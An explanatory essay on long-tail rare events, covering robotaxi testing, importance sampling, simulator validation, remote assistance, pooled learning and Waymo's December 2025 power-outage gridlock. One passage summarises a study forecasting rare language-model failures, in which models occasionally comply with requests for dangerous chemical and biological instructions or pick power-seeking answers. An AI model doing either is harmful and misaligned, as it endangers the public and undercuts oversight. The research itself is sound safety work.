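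A company can also respond by keeping its cars away from situations they can't handle. Waymo found that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent repair, according to NHTSA (2026). NHTSA describes a similar interim remedy for closed construction zones on freeways, which restricted freeway driving. Like pausing the service in storms, these restrictions leave the cars with fewer examples to learn from.

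### What machine learning does with rare examples

A neural network can learn from a single example by memorizing it, and *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) gives a mathematical argument that this can be necessary. An example unlike any other in the training data may be a mistake, such as a mislabeled photograph, or the only example of a rare but genuine kind, and the learner has no way to distinguish the two. If the data have a long tail, enough of these examples are genuine that ignoring them lowers accuracy.

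The growth laws show how much more often a learner fails if it ignores single examples. On a power-law list with exponent a, the kinds met exactly once account for 1 − 1/a times as many future cases as the kinds never met. With a = 2 this is half as many, so a learner that ignored single examples would fail 50% more often than one that learned from them.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the idea in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained many image classifiers on random subsets of the same data and looked for images that a network usually labeled correctly only if it had trained on them. Removing these memorized images from the training data reduced accuracy on new images more than removing the same number of random ones. This is good evidence that memorization helps with rare images, although labeling a photograph correctly is much easier than driving safely past the object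 in it.

Language models learn rare facts poorly. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from about 25% on questions with ten such documents to more than 55% on questions with 10,000. Common facts might be easier to learn, so the researchers retrained a smaller model after deleting some of the relevant documents. Its accuracy on the affected questions fell, which suggests that the number of documents was part of the cause.

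BLOOM is now an old model, but the theory behind the problem has developed since. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) linked false statements to the Good-Turing estimate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. The argument applies to facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. A model can avoid the error by saying that it doesn't know or by looking up the birthday.

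Other researchers have used rare kinds to explain *scaling laws*, the smooth curves by which a model's errors fall as its training data or size increases. In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), Hutter analyzed a learner that remembers everything it has seen and fails on everything else. With power-law frequencies, its error falls as n^−(1 − 1/a), the same rate as the unseen share. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed that a network acquires many separate abilities, the most frequently useful ones first. Each ability might appear abruptly after enough examples, but thousands of these small jumps add up to a smooth curve. They observed this in networks that learned artificial tasks with power-law frequencies.

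But a smooth curve does not prove that the frequencies follow a power law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, so that the features overlap. When the overlap was large, errors fell in inverse proportion to network width for many different frequency distributions, and the language models they examined seemed to be in this regime. Their result concerns model size and does not affect Hutter's argument about the amount of data, but it makes scaling laws weaker evidence about the tail.

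### Learners that generalize

Human drivers can handle some situations they have never met, so the assumption so far that each kind of situation requires its own examples can't be generally true. A person who drives 13,500 miles a year for 63 years covers about 850,000 miles. If a loose horse turns up once per 10 million miles, that person has only about an 8% chance of ever meeting one, yet most people would know to slow down for it.

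A rough calculation shows how well people must cope with unfamiliar situations. Suppose a driver meets one noteworthy situation every hundred miles, and these follow a power law with Mobileye's exponent of 1.25. Over a lifetime, the driver would have 8,500 such encounters, covering about 1,900 different kinds of situation. Even then, about 18% of further encounters would be of a new kind. At RAND's benchmark rate, the expected number of deaths over a lifetime of driving is only 0.009. Even if every death happened in a situation that was new to the driver, only about one first encounter in 200,000 would be fatal. Crashes are more common, at about three per lifetime including unreported ones, but that is at most one per 600 first encounters.

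The figures depend on untested assumptions, but even if there were a hundred times fewer new kinds of situation, people would still nearly always survive their first encounter with one. A new kind of situation leads to a failure only if what the learner already knows doesn't help, so an estimate of a robotaxi's future failure rate based on its unseen share alone is likely to be far too high.

Before starting to drive, a sixteen-year-old has also spent years watching animals move, things fall and other people change their minds. The 850,000 miles don't include this experience, so comparing miles exaggerates how little data people need. Koopman attributes human success partly to this kind of understanding and partly to caution, which gave him time to work out that the dog in the road was on a leash.

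Machines have often failed to generalize in this way. Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing or under-represented in the training data, even if people see it every day. An early vision system his team tested had apparently never trained in rain or near construction sites, and it had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. His 2018 slides show a detector that missed a person standing next to a light pole.

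He also argues that any mistake a self-driving car makes, apart from an equipment defect, is by definition an edge case. This makes the claim impossible to test, because every failure counts as evidence of too little training. The school bus incidents could equally have come from conflicting instructions or a wrong answer from a remote worker.

More recent driving models are designed to reason about what they see. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that explains in words what matters in a scene before choosing a path. On difficult cases, it planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that only predicted a path, and it had fewer close encounters in simulation. This suggests that reasoning helps, but NVIDIA tested its own model, and an average improvement of 12% could come from handling familiar difficulties better without any progress on new ones.

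Reasoning could make a large difference in Koopman's example of a man with his hand on a stop-sign pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let him cross if he wants to, and then drive on. If he is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until he turns the sign around. A model that understands why the worker is there could get this right without training on that exact scene, but even if it explains the scene fluently, that does not guarantee that the car will wait.

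Test sets for rare scenes are still small. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) contains 4,021 driving segments with situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. People rated several possible paths for each scene, and a model scores well if its path is close to one they rated highly. The recorded traffic can't react to the model's choice, so the test cannot measure whether the car would recover from its own mistake. Even if a model chose an acceptable path in all 4,021 segments, the rule of three would only put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.07% of such scenes. Some of the scenes may also resemble ones in the model's training data.

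A more direct test would use first encounters on the road. A company could fix its list of kinds in advance, mark each encounter that is the first of its kind, and record whether the car handles it without help. On the assumptions above, people crash in at most one first encounter in 600, so a fleet would need about 1,800 first encounters without a crash to show that it does at least that well. A fleet with an unseen share of 7% would collect that many in about 26,000 encounters.

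## Simulation, targeted testing and asking for help

A fleet on public roads has to wait for its 26,000 encounters, because engineers aren't allowed to test robotaxis by releasing horses onto a highway. In a simulator they can include a horse in every run, but they then have to work out what the results imply for real roads, where loose horses are rare.

### How importance sampling works

Suppose that in simulated traffic another driver cuts in dangerously close to the test car once per 10,000 trips, and the car crashes in one out of 100 of these cut-ins. The car then crashes once per million trips. Estimating the crash rate to within 20% takes about 96 crashes, so an engineer would need to simulate about 96 million trips in ordinary traffic.

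The engineer can instead make the other driver cut in on every trip. The car now crashes once per 100 trips, so 96 crashes take only about 9,600 trips. Since the cut-ins are 10,000 times as common as in ordinary traffic, each crash gets a weight of 1/10,000. Adding up the weights and dividing by the number of trips again gives a crash rate of one in a million.

Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. If x describes everything that happens in a run, P(x) is its probability in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic, then each run has the weight

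W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

and the estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that end in a crash, divided by the number of all runs.

The estimate is correct on average as long as q(x) is above zero for everything that can lead to a crash. An engineer who stages a cut-in on every trip will never see the crashes that happen without one. Staging a cut-in on only half the trips makes it possible to observe those crashes too, but doubles the number of trips needed to about 19,200.

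A method can be correct on average and still give a bad estimate. Suppose half of the car's crashes come from cut-ins and half from other drivers running red lights. The engineer raises the cut-in crashes to one in 100 trips but leaves the red-light crashes at one in two million. Over 9,600 trips, the chance of seeing no red-light crash is 99.5%. The estimate is then half the true rate, and the 96 cut-in crashes make it look precise to within 20%. In the remaining 0.5% of cases, a single red-light crash with a weight of about 1 pushes the estimate to roughly 100 times the true rate.

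Long runs cause a similar problem. A simulator chooses the other drivers' moves many times per second, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for these choices. If each ratio were equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the average squared weight after 100 choices would be 1.25^100, or about 5 billion. The number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to this average. If the engineer altered only two of the 100 choices, the average squared weight would be about 1.6. Importance sampling therefore works best when the simulator alters only a few choices, at the right moments.

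### Tests that are thousands of times faster

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose those moments. They built simulated traffic from recordings of real drivers and let nearly all the cars behave naturally nearly all the time. At critical moments, the network could make a selected car do something dangerous, with a probability it had learned. Each evaluation ended when the estimated crash rate was precise to within 30% at 90% confidence. Reaching that precision in ordinary traffic takes about 30 crashes.

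| Test | Runs needed in ordinary traffic | Runs needed in altered traffic | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 meters | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometers | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
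| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the 400-meter highway, the altered traffic raised the crash rate about 20,000-fold, from 1.6 per 10 million runs to 3.2 per thousand. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,400 runs would have been enough. Because the weights were uneven, the researchers needed 91,000 on average, nearly ten times as many.

They also ran about 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic and got matching results for the crash rate, crash types and impact speeds. This is strong evidence that the method reproduces the results of ordinary simulation with far fewer runs.

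The evidence from the tracks, where a real Lincoln running the open-source driving system Autoware drove among virtual cars, is weaker. Nobody could check the result against 25 million ordinary laps. At least about 25 of the 156 tests must have ended in a virtual crash to give the stated precision. As in the red-light example, such a sample can look precise while missing a whole type of crash.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the average matches that of ordinary simulated traffic. They varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but mostly left out weather, road signs and temporary changes to the road.

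### The curse of rarity

Rare events also make training harder. Training adjusts a neural network after each batch of examples, in the direction that would have improved its average performance on that batch. If each batch has 1,000 random examples, a one-in-a-million event appears on average in only one batch out of 1,000. The ordinary examples may teach the network nothing about that event, but they still push it in random directions.

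Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this combination of rare events and very complicated surroundings the curse of rarity. They prove that if the adjustments from ordinary examples average to zero, leaving those examples out greatly reduces the variance of the overall adjustment without changing its expected value. Under a further simplifying assumption, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million for a one-in-a-million event.

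Feng and colleagues trained two networks to control the eight cars nearest a test car and make it crash. One learned from every moment and made no progress. The other learned only from critical moments, 0.7% of the total, and found several ways to cause a crash, including one in which three cars boxed in the test car.

This works only if someone can tell which moments are critical. That is fairly easy when cars are about to collide, but Liu and Feng acknowledge that it is difficult in general. They mention Tesla's proposal to run its software silently while a person drives and flag moments when the two disagree, although they found no published details. This could find useful cases among billions of ordinary miles, but it would miss any that the person and the software both get wrong.

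Liu and Feng also argue that the rarity of dangerous events causes the trouble, and that it is not essential whether their distribution is long-tailed. This is right for estimating a single crash rate and for the noise in training, but the distribution matters for repairs. Although Koopman's two fleets meet surprises equally often, only the fleet with few kinds of surprise can have most of them fixed within a billion miles.

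### An independent driving test

In October 2026, a group led by the University of Michigan published a two-part proposal for testing self-driving cars without access to their software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests. The first resembles a driver's license exam, with set situations at several levels of difficulty. The second uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate in simulated city traffic.

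Recordings of normal driving contain too few crashes to copy, so the researchers generated crashes by simulating human errors. In their simulation, each driver sometimes overlooks one of the six nearest road users for a while. They adjusted how often each type of error happens until the mix of crash types resembled the mix in local crash statistics. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan.

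Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to Autoware in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. Autoware passed 6 of the exam's 14 parts, where a single collision meant failure. It handled traffic lights and cars cutting in without a collision, but hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs. In the simulated traffic it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver.

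The simulated traffic also revealed a fault that nobody had been looking for. If another car entered a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware tried to plan a new path and got stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

These results apply to Autoware, an open-source system, and date from at least May 2025, when a preprint, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), gave the same crash rate. The researchers also supplied Autoware with the exact position of every other road user, so the rate leaves out any crashes it would have caused by failing to detect someone. A Tesla running the company's Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases it attempted on a track. Even if the researchers had picked those ten at random, the result would only put an upper limit of 26% on its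 failure rate in such cases.

### Where to aim the tests

Targeted tests find more failures only if engineers aim them well. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, compare targeted tests with ordinary driving using a model in which a car has one fault and engineers repair it as soon as it causes a failure. If the fault affects a share q of ordinary situations, the expected failure rate after t random tests is

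q × (1 − q)^t

Targeted testing replaces the q in the bracket with the chance that a targeted test exposes the fault, which can be higher or lower.

Suppose engineers divide driving into 100 classes of situation and give each class 1% of their tests. A class that makes up 0.1% of driving gets ten times as many tests as it would in ordinary driving, while one that makes up 20% gets a twentieth as many. The engineers will probably find a fault confined to the rare class sooner, but a fault in the common class may matter more. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of self-driving cars' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand.

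Engineers can also search directly for inputs that cause a failure. This search can find failures too rare ever to happen in use, and it can miss common ones if it starts in the wrong place. Each failure found helps engineers repair the system, but the number found is not an estimate of the failure rate.

### What a simulator leaves out

Engineers cannot oversample a kind of situation that their simulator does not contain. If such situations account for 30% of the real risk and the simulator reproduces everything else perfectly, the estimate converges to 70% of the true failure rate. More runs do not remove this error, and importance sampling only makes the estimate converge faster.

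Zhao and colleagues separate sampling error, which shrinks with more runs, from the simulator's bias, which remains until somebody improves the simulator. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real situations, a rate of 3.4%. An early simulator gives 2.25% and fails their test of agreement. An improved one passes, and 50,000 further runs on it produce a confidence interval from 2.7% to 3.0%. That interval is for the rate in the simulator, and the 500 real situations are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1.8% to 5%.

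Checking a simulator against rare failures therefore requires real failures. To notice a 30% shortfall, engineers need to know the car's real failure rate to within about 30%, which takes around 43 failures. At the human rate, 43 deaths take 3.9 billion miles, so simulation does not avoid RAND's problem if the simulator has to be validated on deaths. Validating it on injury crashes is more practical, because 43 of them take about 64 million miles at the rate Waymo reports.

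A simulator can match the real crash total without containing the right kinds of crashes, because exaggerating one danger can make up for leaving out another. The Michigan simulation matches closely partly because the researchers tuned it to crash statistics. Those statistics also describe human mistakes. A man resting his hand on a stop-sign pole rarely confuses a human driver, so a simulator built from human crashes could easily leave him out.

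Generative world models might fill some of these gaps. They learn from large amounts of video and other data to produce new scenes that respond to the car's actions. Such a model could combine snow, a parade and a fallen traffic light even if no camera had recorded them together. Liu and colleagues think these models have shown potential for simulating sensor data and human behavior, and they name NVIDIA's Cosmos as one they could add. They did not use one in their tests, so their results are not evidence that adding one would work.

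Besides realistic pictures, importance sampling requires the probability of each scene in real traffic, and a model that can draw a horse on a freeway may have no reliable estimate of how often one appears there. The people and animals must also behave as they would in real traffic. Developers could test the model by withholding one kind of situation, such as school buses, from the training data and comparing the cars' failures in generated scenes with their failures on the road. If a world model correctly supplied half of the missing 30%, the estimate would rise from 70% to 85% of the true rate.

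### Extrapolating from milder events

Engineers can sometimes estimate the rate of an event that hasn't happened yet from milder events of the same type. For near misses between cars and pedestrians, they could measure the time between the pedestrian leaving a spot and the car reaching it. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 gaps of less than 2 seconds, 1,000 of less than 1.5 seconds, 100 of less than 1 second and 10 of less than half a second. The count falls tenfold with each half-second reduction, so one would expect about one collision, where the gap is zero.

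*Extreme value theory* explains why the pattern might continue. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three types of distribution, regardless of how the rest of the data are distributed. In the Gumbel type, the logarithm of the chance of exceeding a high value falls roughly in a straight line as that value increases, as in the pedestrian example. Engineers can then fit a line to the most extreme values they have and extend it.

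The forecast fails if collisions have different causes from near misses. For example, attentive drivers may produce nearly all the half-second gaps, while distracted drivers produce nearly all the collisions. Some failures also give no gradual warning. A car that misclassifies a flooded road as merely wet may drive normally until it is in the water.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, applied the theory to language models. A model may refuse a dangerous request in every test, yet have a small chance of complying if someone asks again. The researchers measured this chance for each request. Like the gap in the pedestrian example, it shows how close the model came to failing even when it didn't.

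They found that the negative logarithm of the highest chance of failure on any one request tended to fall as a power of the number of requests. Suppose the request most likely to cause a failure among 100 does so once in 100 million attempts (10^−8), and the one most likely among 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10^−4). The negative logarithm has halved, from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the highest chance will be one in 100 among 10,000 requests and one in ten among 100,000. A developer who had tested only 1,000 requests would probably have seen no failure.

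Jones and colleagues fitted the line using only the ten highest chances in each test set. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, and up to 500,000 for some other measures. Their main tests concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they usually measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence instead of the chance of any useful answer.

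The forecasts of the highest chance were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, this rose to 86%. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Assuming a bell curve for the same scores gave a larger average error, 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the highest chance, making the model look too safe, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

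In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. In three cases out of four, they correctly predicted whether the highest chance of the keyword appearing would exceed 50%. They also gave a model many developer instructions and forecast, with some success, the highest chance that any of them would lead it to choose a misaligned answer, such as a power-seeking one, to a multiple-choice question with two options. A model may act differently, though, when it isn't given options to choose from.

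This is useful evidence that rare failures can be predicted before they occur, but the study extrapolated over at most three powers of ten. Companies process billions of requests a day, so a developer who tested 1,000 would have to extrapolate over at least six. The study also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source. People who want to misuse a model will change their requests when the first ones fail, and developers cannot predict how the new requests will do from a line fitted to the old ones. All the models date from 2024, and a forecast for one model does not carry over to its successor.

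### Stopping or asking a person

If a car can detect that a situation is unfamiliar and either stop safely or request help from a person, it doesn't need to have learned the right response. This could protect passengers in kinds of situations that the fleet has never encountered and engineers have never simulated.

Koopman thinks that by employing remote assistants, companies have in effect conceded that they cannot train their cars for every edge case. He says remote assistance works only if the car knows when to ask for help, the assistant understands the scene, there is enough time and control to resolve the problem, and the assistant rarely makes a mistake.

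Deciding when to ask for help is difficult because machine-learning systems are often overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. Koopman gives the example of a system trained on dry and wet roads that arbitrarily treats a damp road as fully dry. A frozen road may be easier to recognize as unfamiliar because it is very different from anything in the training data.

A more sensitive detector catches more of these cases but also raises more false alarms. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 99% of the unfamiliar ones and 1% of the familiar ones. Out of 100,000 situations, it flags 99 unfamiliar ones and 999 familiar ones, so about nine in ten requests for help are unnecessary. It also misses one unfamiliar situation, in which the car keeps driving without requesting help.

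Developers can test a detector by leaving some kinds of situation out of the training data and seeing whether the car asks for help. If it does so for all of about 300 omitted kinds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate. This test requires far less experience than learning how to respond to all 300 kinds, but the result applies only to new kinds that resemble the omitted ones.

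A remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a scene, and at 30 miles per hour a car covers 440 feet in ten seconds. The car therefore usually has to stop or slow down before help arrives, which can be dangerous in itself because hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. In the Michigan simulation, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. Liu and colleagues also mention reports that Cruise's robotaxis blocked intersections in San Francisco.

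The assistant may also lack information. A view of the street at the moment of the request won't show that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile earlier, so Koopman suggests that assistants may need to review what happened before the request. If each of his four conditions held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold in 96% of unfamiliar situations, and at least one would fail in the other 4%. That is much more often than human drivers crash in a first encounter, which is one time in 600 on the earlier assumptions, but most of these failures would probably cause a delay or a bad maneuver instead of a crash.

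Requests for help also provide training data, since each comes with a person's answer. But they include only situations that the car recognized as difficult. If a robotaxi company used its log of calls to estimate its unseen share, it would leave out the unfamiliar situations its cars drove through without asking for help, which may be the most dangerous.

Whether a company can afford this depends on how often its cars request help. Koopman raises the question of cost but gives no rate of requests. For a fleet that drives 6 million miles a week, one two-minute request per 1,000 miles adds up to 200 hours of work a week, which requires slightly more than one person on duty around the clock. One request per 10 miles would require about 120 people on duty at all times, and more during a power cut, when many cars request help at once.

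## What many copies learning in parallel gain, and where the gain stops

When a remote assistant tells one robotaxi how to get past a stuck railroad gate, the company can add the answer to the training data for its whole fleet. A human taxi driver who learns the same thing can tell only a few colleagues. A *copy* is one of many running instances of the same trained AI system. *Pooled experience* is the experience of many copies, gathered and used to improve all of them.

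### The case for pooled learning

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the best-known case for learning in parallel in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He argues that current models are much less useful than they could be because they don't learn on the job the way employees do. Once they can, he expects copies to do different jobs and merge what they learn, so that one AI in effect learns every job in the world. He thinks this could make it superintelligent without any further progress in algorithms. His earlier essay *What fully automated firms will look like* applies the idea to management. A human chief executive can't directly oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI executive could plan every product and answer every customer.

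Anthropic reported in 2026 that it was running 30,000 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) at once on an internal platform. That many agents accumulate about 82 years of experience a day, or 360 working years of 2,000 hours each. Suppose a certain type of accounting fraud turns up once per 1,000 working years. An accountant would have a 4% chance of seeing it in a 40-year career, while 30,000 agents working on accounts day and night would see a case about every three days.

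Second, the copies must learn from the case. Training normally ends before customers use a model, and whatever the model works out during a task is lost unless the developer collects it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel rejects the idea that a million copies of an automated researcher could solve this problem while lacking a child's basic learning abilities. He compares the idea to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. He expected human-level learning on the job to arrive gradually over another 5 to 10 years, so he did not expect the first company to make progress on it to dominate the market.

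*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that people would find ways to build around what existing models can do. Robotaxis are evidence for this, because their makers already pool experience even though the cars don't learn by themselves. Engineers collect the cases, retrain or reprogram the system, and send an update to every car. But a repair can take weeks or, as with the school buses, many months.

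### What a thousand copies add

If 1,000 copies each do the same work for as long as one copy would, together they have 1,000 times as many encounters. Under the growth laws for a power-law list, the number of kinds met grows as n^(1/a) and the unseen share falls as n^−(1 − 1/a), where n is the number of encounters and a is the tail exponent, so the gain depends on a.

| Tail exponent | Kinds met by 1,000 copies, compared with one | Unseen share divided by |
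|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 32 times as many | 32 |
| a = 1.5 | 100 times | 10 |
| a = 1.25 | 250 times | 4 |
| a = 1.1 | 530 times | 1.9 |

The two numbers in each row multiply to about 1,000. When the tail is heavy, the copies keep finding new kinds of situation, but each new kind is so rare that knowing it hardly helps.

At a = 2, a single copy that has 10,000 encounters in a year knows about 138 kinds by the end, and one encounter in 145 is still new to it. A thousand copies that pool their experience know about 4,400 kinds by the end of the year, and only one encounter in 4,600 is new. The single copy would need a thousand years to learn as much. A customer who can tolerate one unfamiliar case in 1,000 would wait less than three weeks for the pooled system and about 48 years for the single copy. If there were only 1,000 kinds, the pooled copies would meet nearly all of them in a year.

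With Mobileye's exponent of 1.25, the same thousandfold increase reduces the unseen share much less, from 28% for one copy with 1,000 encounters to 7% for a thousand such copies together. A developer would be better off improving how the system handles unfamiliar situations than adding copies.

Even at a = 2, the company's total number of surprises rises. Each copy's next encounter is 32 times less likely to be unfamiliar, which makes each customer safer. But 1,000 copies are having encounters, so the company meets about 32 times as many unfamiliar situations per day as it would with one copy, and has more incidents to explain.

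### When copies share the same day

These figures assume that encounters are independent. A thousand cars in one city share the same weather, roadworks and football crowds, so their combined hours provide less varied experience than the same number of independent hours would.

Suppose m copies each produce one observation, such as whether a car had a failure that day. Let each observation have variance σ², and let r be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The variance of the sum contains m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) terms of rσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

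σ² × (1 + (m − 1)r) / m

The average of n independent observations has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information:

n = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With r = 0.01, 1,000 observations are worth about 91 independent ones, and 10,000 are worth 99. No number of observations can be worth more than 1/r, which is 100.

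Ordinary weather can produce a correlation of 0.01 between two cars' failures on the same day. Suppose each car has a 0.67% chance of a failure on nine days out of ten and a 4% chance on the tenth, when the roads are icy. The average chance is about 1%. If the cars have nothing in common apart from the ice, the correlation is the variance of the daily chance divided by 1% × 99%, and this comes to about 0.01.

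Adding days helps much more than adding cars. For the same total of 1,000 car-days, 100 cars driving for ten days give about 500 effective observations if the days are independent, while 1,000 cars driving for one day give 91. The simple Poisson model treats ten drivers over one year as equivalent to one driver over ten years, but they are not equivalent when the drivers share conditions.

The same problem distorts estimates of the unseen share. If 50 robotaxis call for help at the same street parade, the parade appears in the log 50 times. It then no longer counts as a kind of event seen only once, so the Good-Turing estimate comes out too low. A company can correct this by logging each parade once, however many cars it holds up.

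Whether shared software counts as a correlation depends on what is being estimated. If it is how often one version of Waymo's software fails, it helps that every car runs that version, because each car's miles are evidence about all the others. But all of Waymo's cars together are closer to a single observation of how reliable self-driving software is in general.

### Work the copies never do, and results that come late

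Copies also learn only about the situations they are deployed in. Thirty thousand agents that write software learn nothing about calming a frightened patient, however long they run. Waymo's published driving record contains hardly any snow. If customers give agents the routine cases and keep the difficult ones for their own staff, the pooled record will be enormous but contain almost none of the difficult ones.

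Some results also take years to appear. Suppose 30,000 agents each design a roof today. If leaks occur at a constant rate of one per roof every ten years, the agents should have a first leak to learn from within about three hours of all the roofs being built. If the leaks come from corrosion that takes at least eight years to get through the metal, the agents can't learn from any leaks for at least eight years, whether they designed one roof or 30,000. By then the developer will have replaced the agents many times, so the leaks will be evidence about agents that are no longer in use.

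Observing many copies at once shortens the wait for a first failure only if some copies fail early. Tax audits, drug side effects and the consequences of a bad hire may each fall somewhere between problems that can appear at any time and problems that appear only after a long delay.

### Events that come to a whole city at once

A *calendar-bound event* affects a whole place or system at once, so adding copies there does not make it happen sooner. If a city has a major power cut once a decade, a company waits ten years on average to see one, whether it has one car there or a million.

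Spreading the copies out shortens the wait for a rare event. A company that operates in 50 independent cities can expect five such power cuts a year, or one about every ten weeks. By the rule of three, it has a 95% chance of meeting at least one within about seven months, compared with 30 years for a company in a single city. If the cities fail in groups of five because they share a power grid, the average wait rises from ten weeks to a year, and the company needs three years to be 95% sure of meeting one. Some events, such as a pandemic or a worldwide financial crisis, affect every city at once, so expanding to more cities does not make the company meet them more often.

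A large fleet in the affected city collects more detail when the event happens, but 7,000 encounters during one power cut all come from the same event. If the correlation among them were 0.01, they would provide less information than 100 independent encounters, and that information would describe only how one city behaves on one day.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. Sometimes, however, a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and stands still until somebody answers. Waymo introduced this check out of caution when its service was young, and says the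 check had worked during smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Its systems detected the first dark traffic signals around noon, and 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between then and 11 p.m. For about five hours they had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stayed at dark intersections while traffic built up around them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

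Queueing can explain how five calm hours turned into gridlock so quickly. Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. If 18 arrive a minute, hardly anyone waits long. If 24 arrive, the backlog grows by four a minute, and after half an hour 120 cars are waiting about six minutes each. A waiting car may also block other cars, which then need help too. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points to pictures of robotaxis blocking one another and says the gridlock may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent, because some cars have to move before others can.

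Waymo has not published how many requests there were or how many assistants were working that evening. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles. Without these figures, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether preventing the backlog would have taken a few more assistants or hundreds.

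The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of needing outside help, about two per car. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, but people had to retrieve it after at least 63. SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled *robotaxis* must be a count of stops, because only 829 cars were in the area. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, also describes nearly 1,600 stoppages. Waymo says that other drivers and ordinary congestion, not dark signals, caused some of them.

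A few badly placed cars were enough to hold up emergency crews. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car cautiously sent a request and waited, and the assistants could probably have answered them all if only ten cars had been on the road. Waymo could have sent small groups of cars through many power cuts without discovering the problem, because the backlog arose only when hundreds of copies in the fleet sent the same request at once.

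Waymo also now gets an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there have more context and ask less often. It sent such updates to its whole fleet. It also told the city hearing that it had given its emergency hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritizing problems.

This is pooled learning much as Patel describes it, except that engineers did the learning. A car in Atlanta can now benefit from one bad evening in San Francisco. But only the next large power cut will really test the repairs, and a company operating in ten independent cities, each with one such event a decade, would wait about a year for it. Simulating one would be quicker, provided that the simulator includes the assistants and their queue as well as the traffic.

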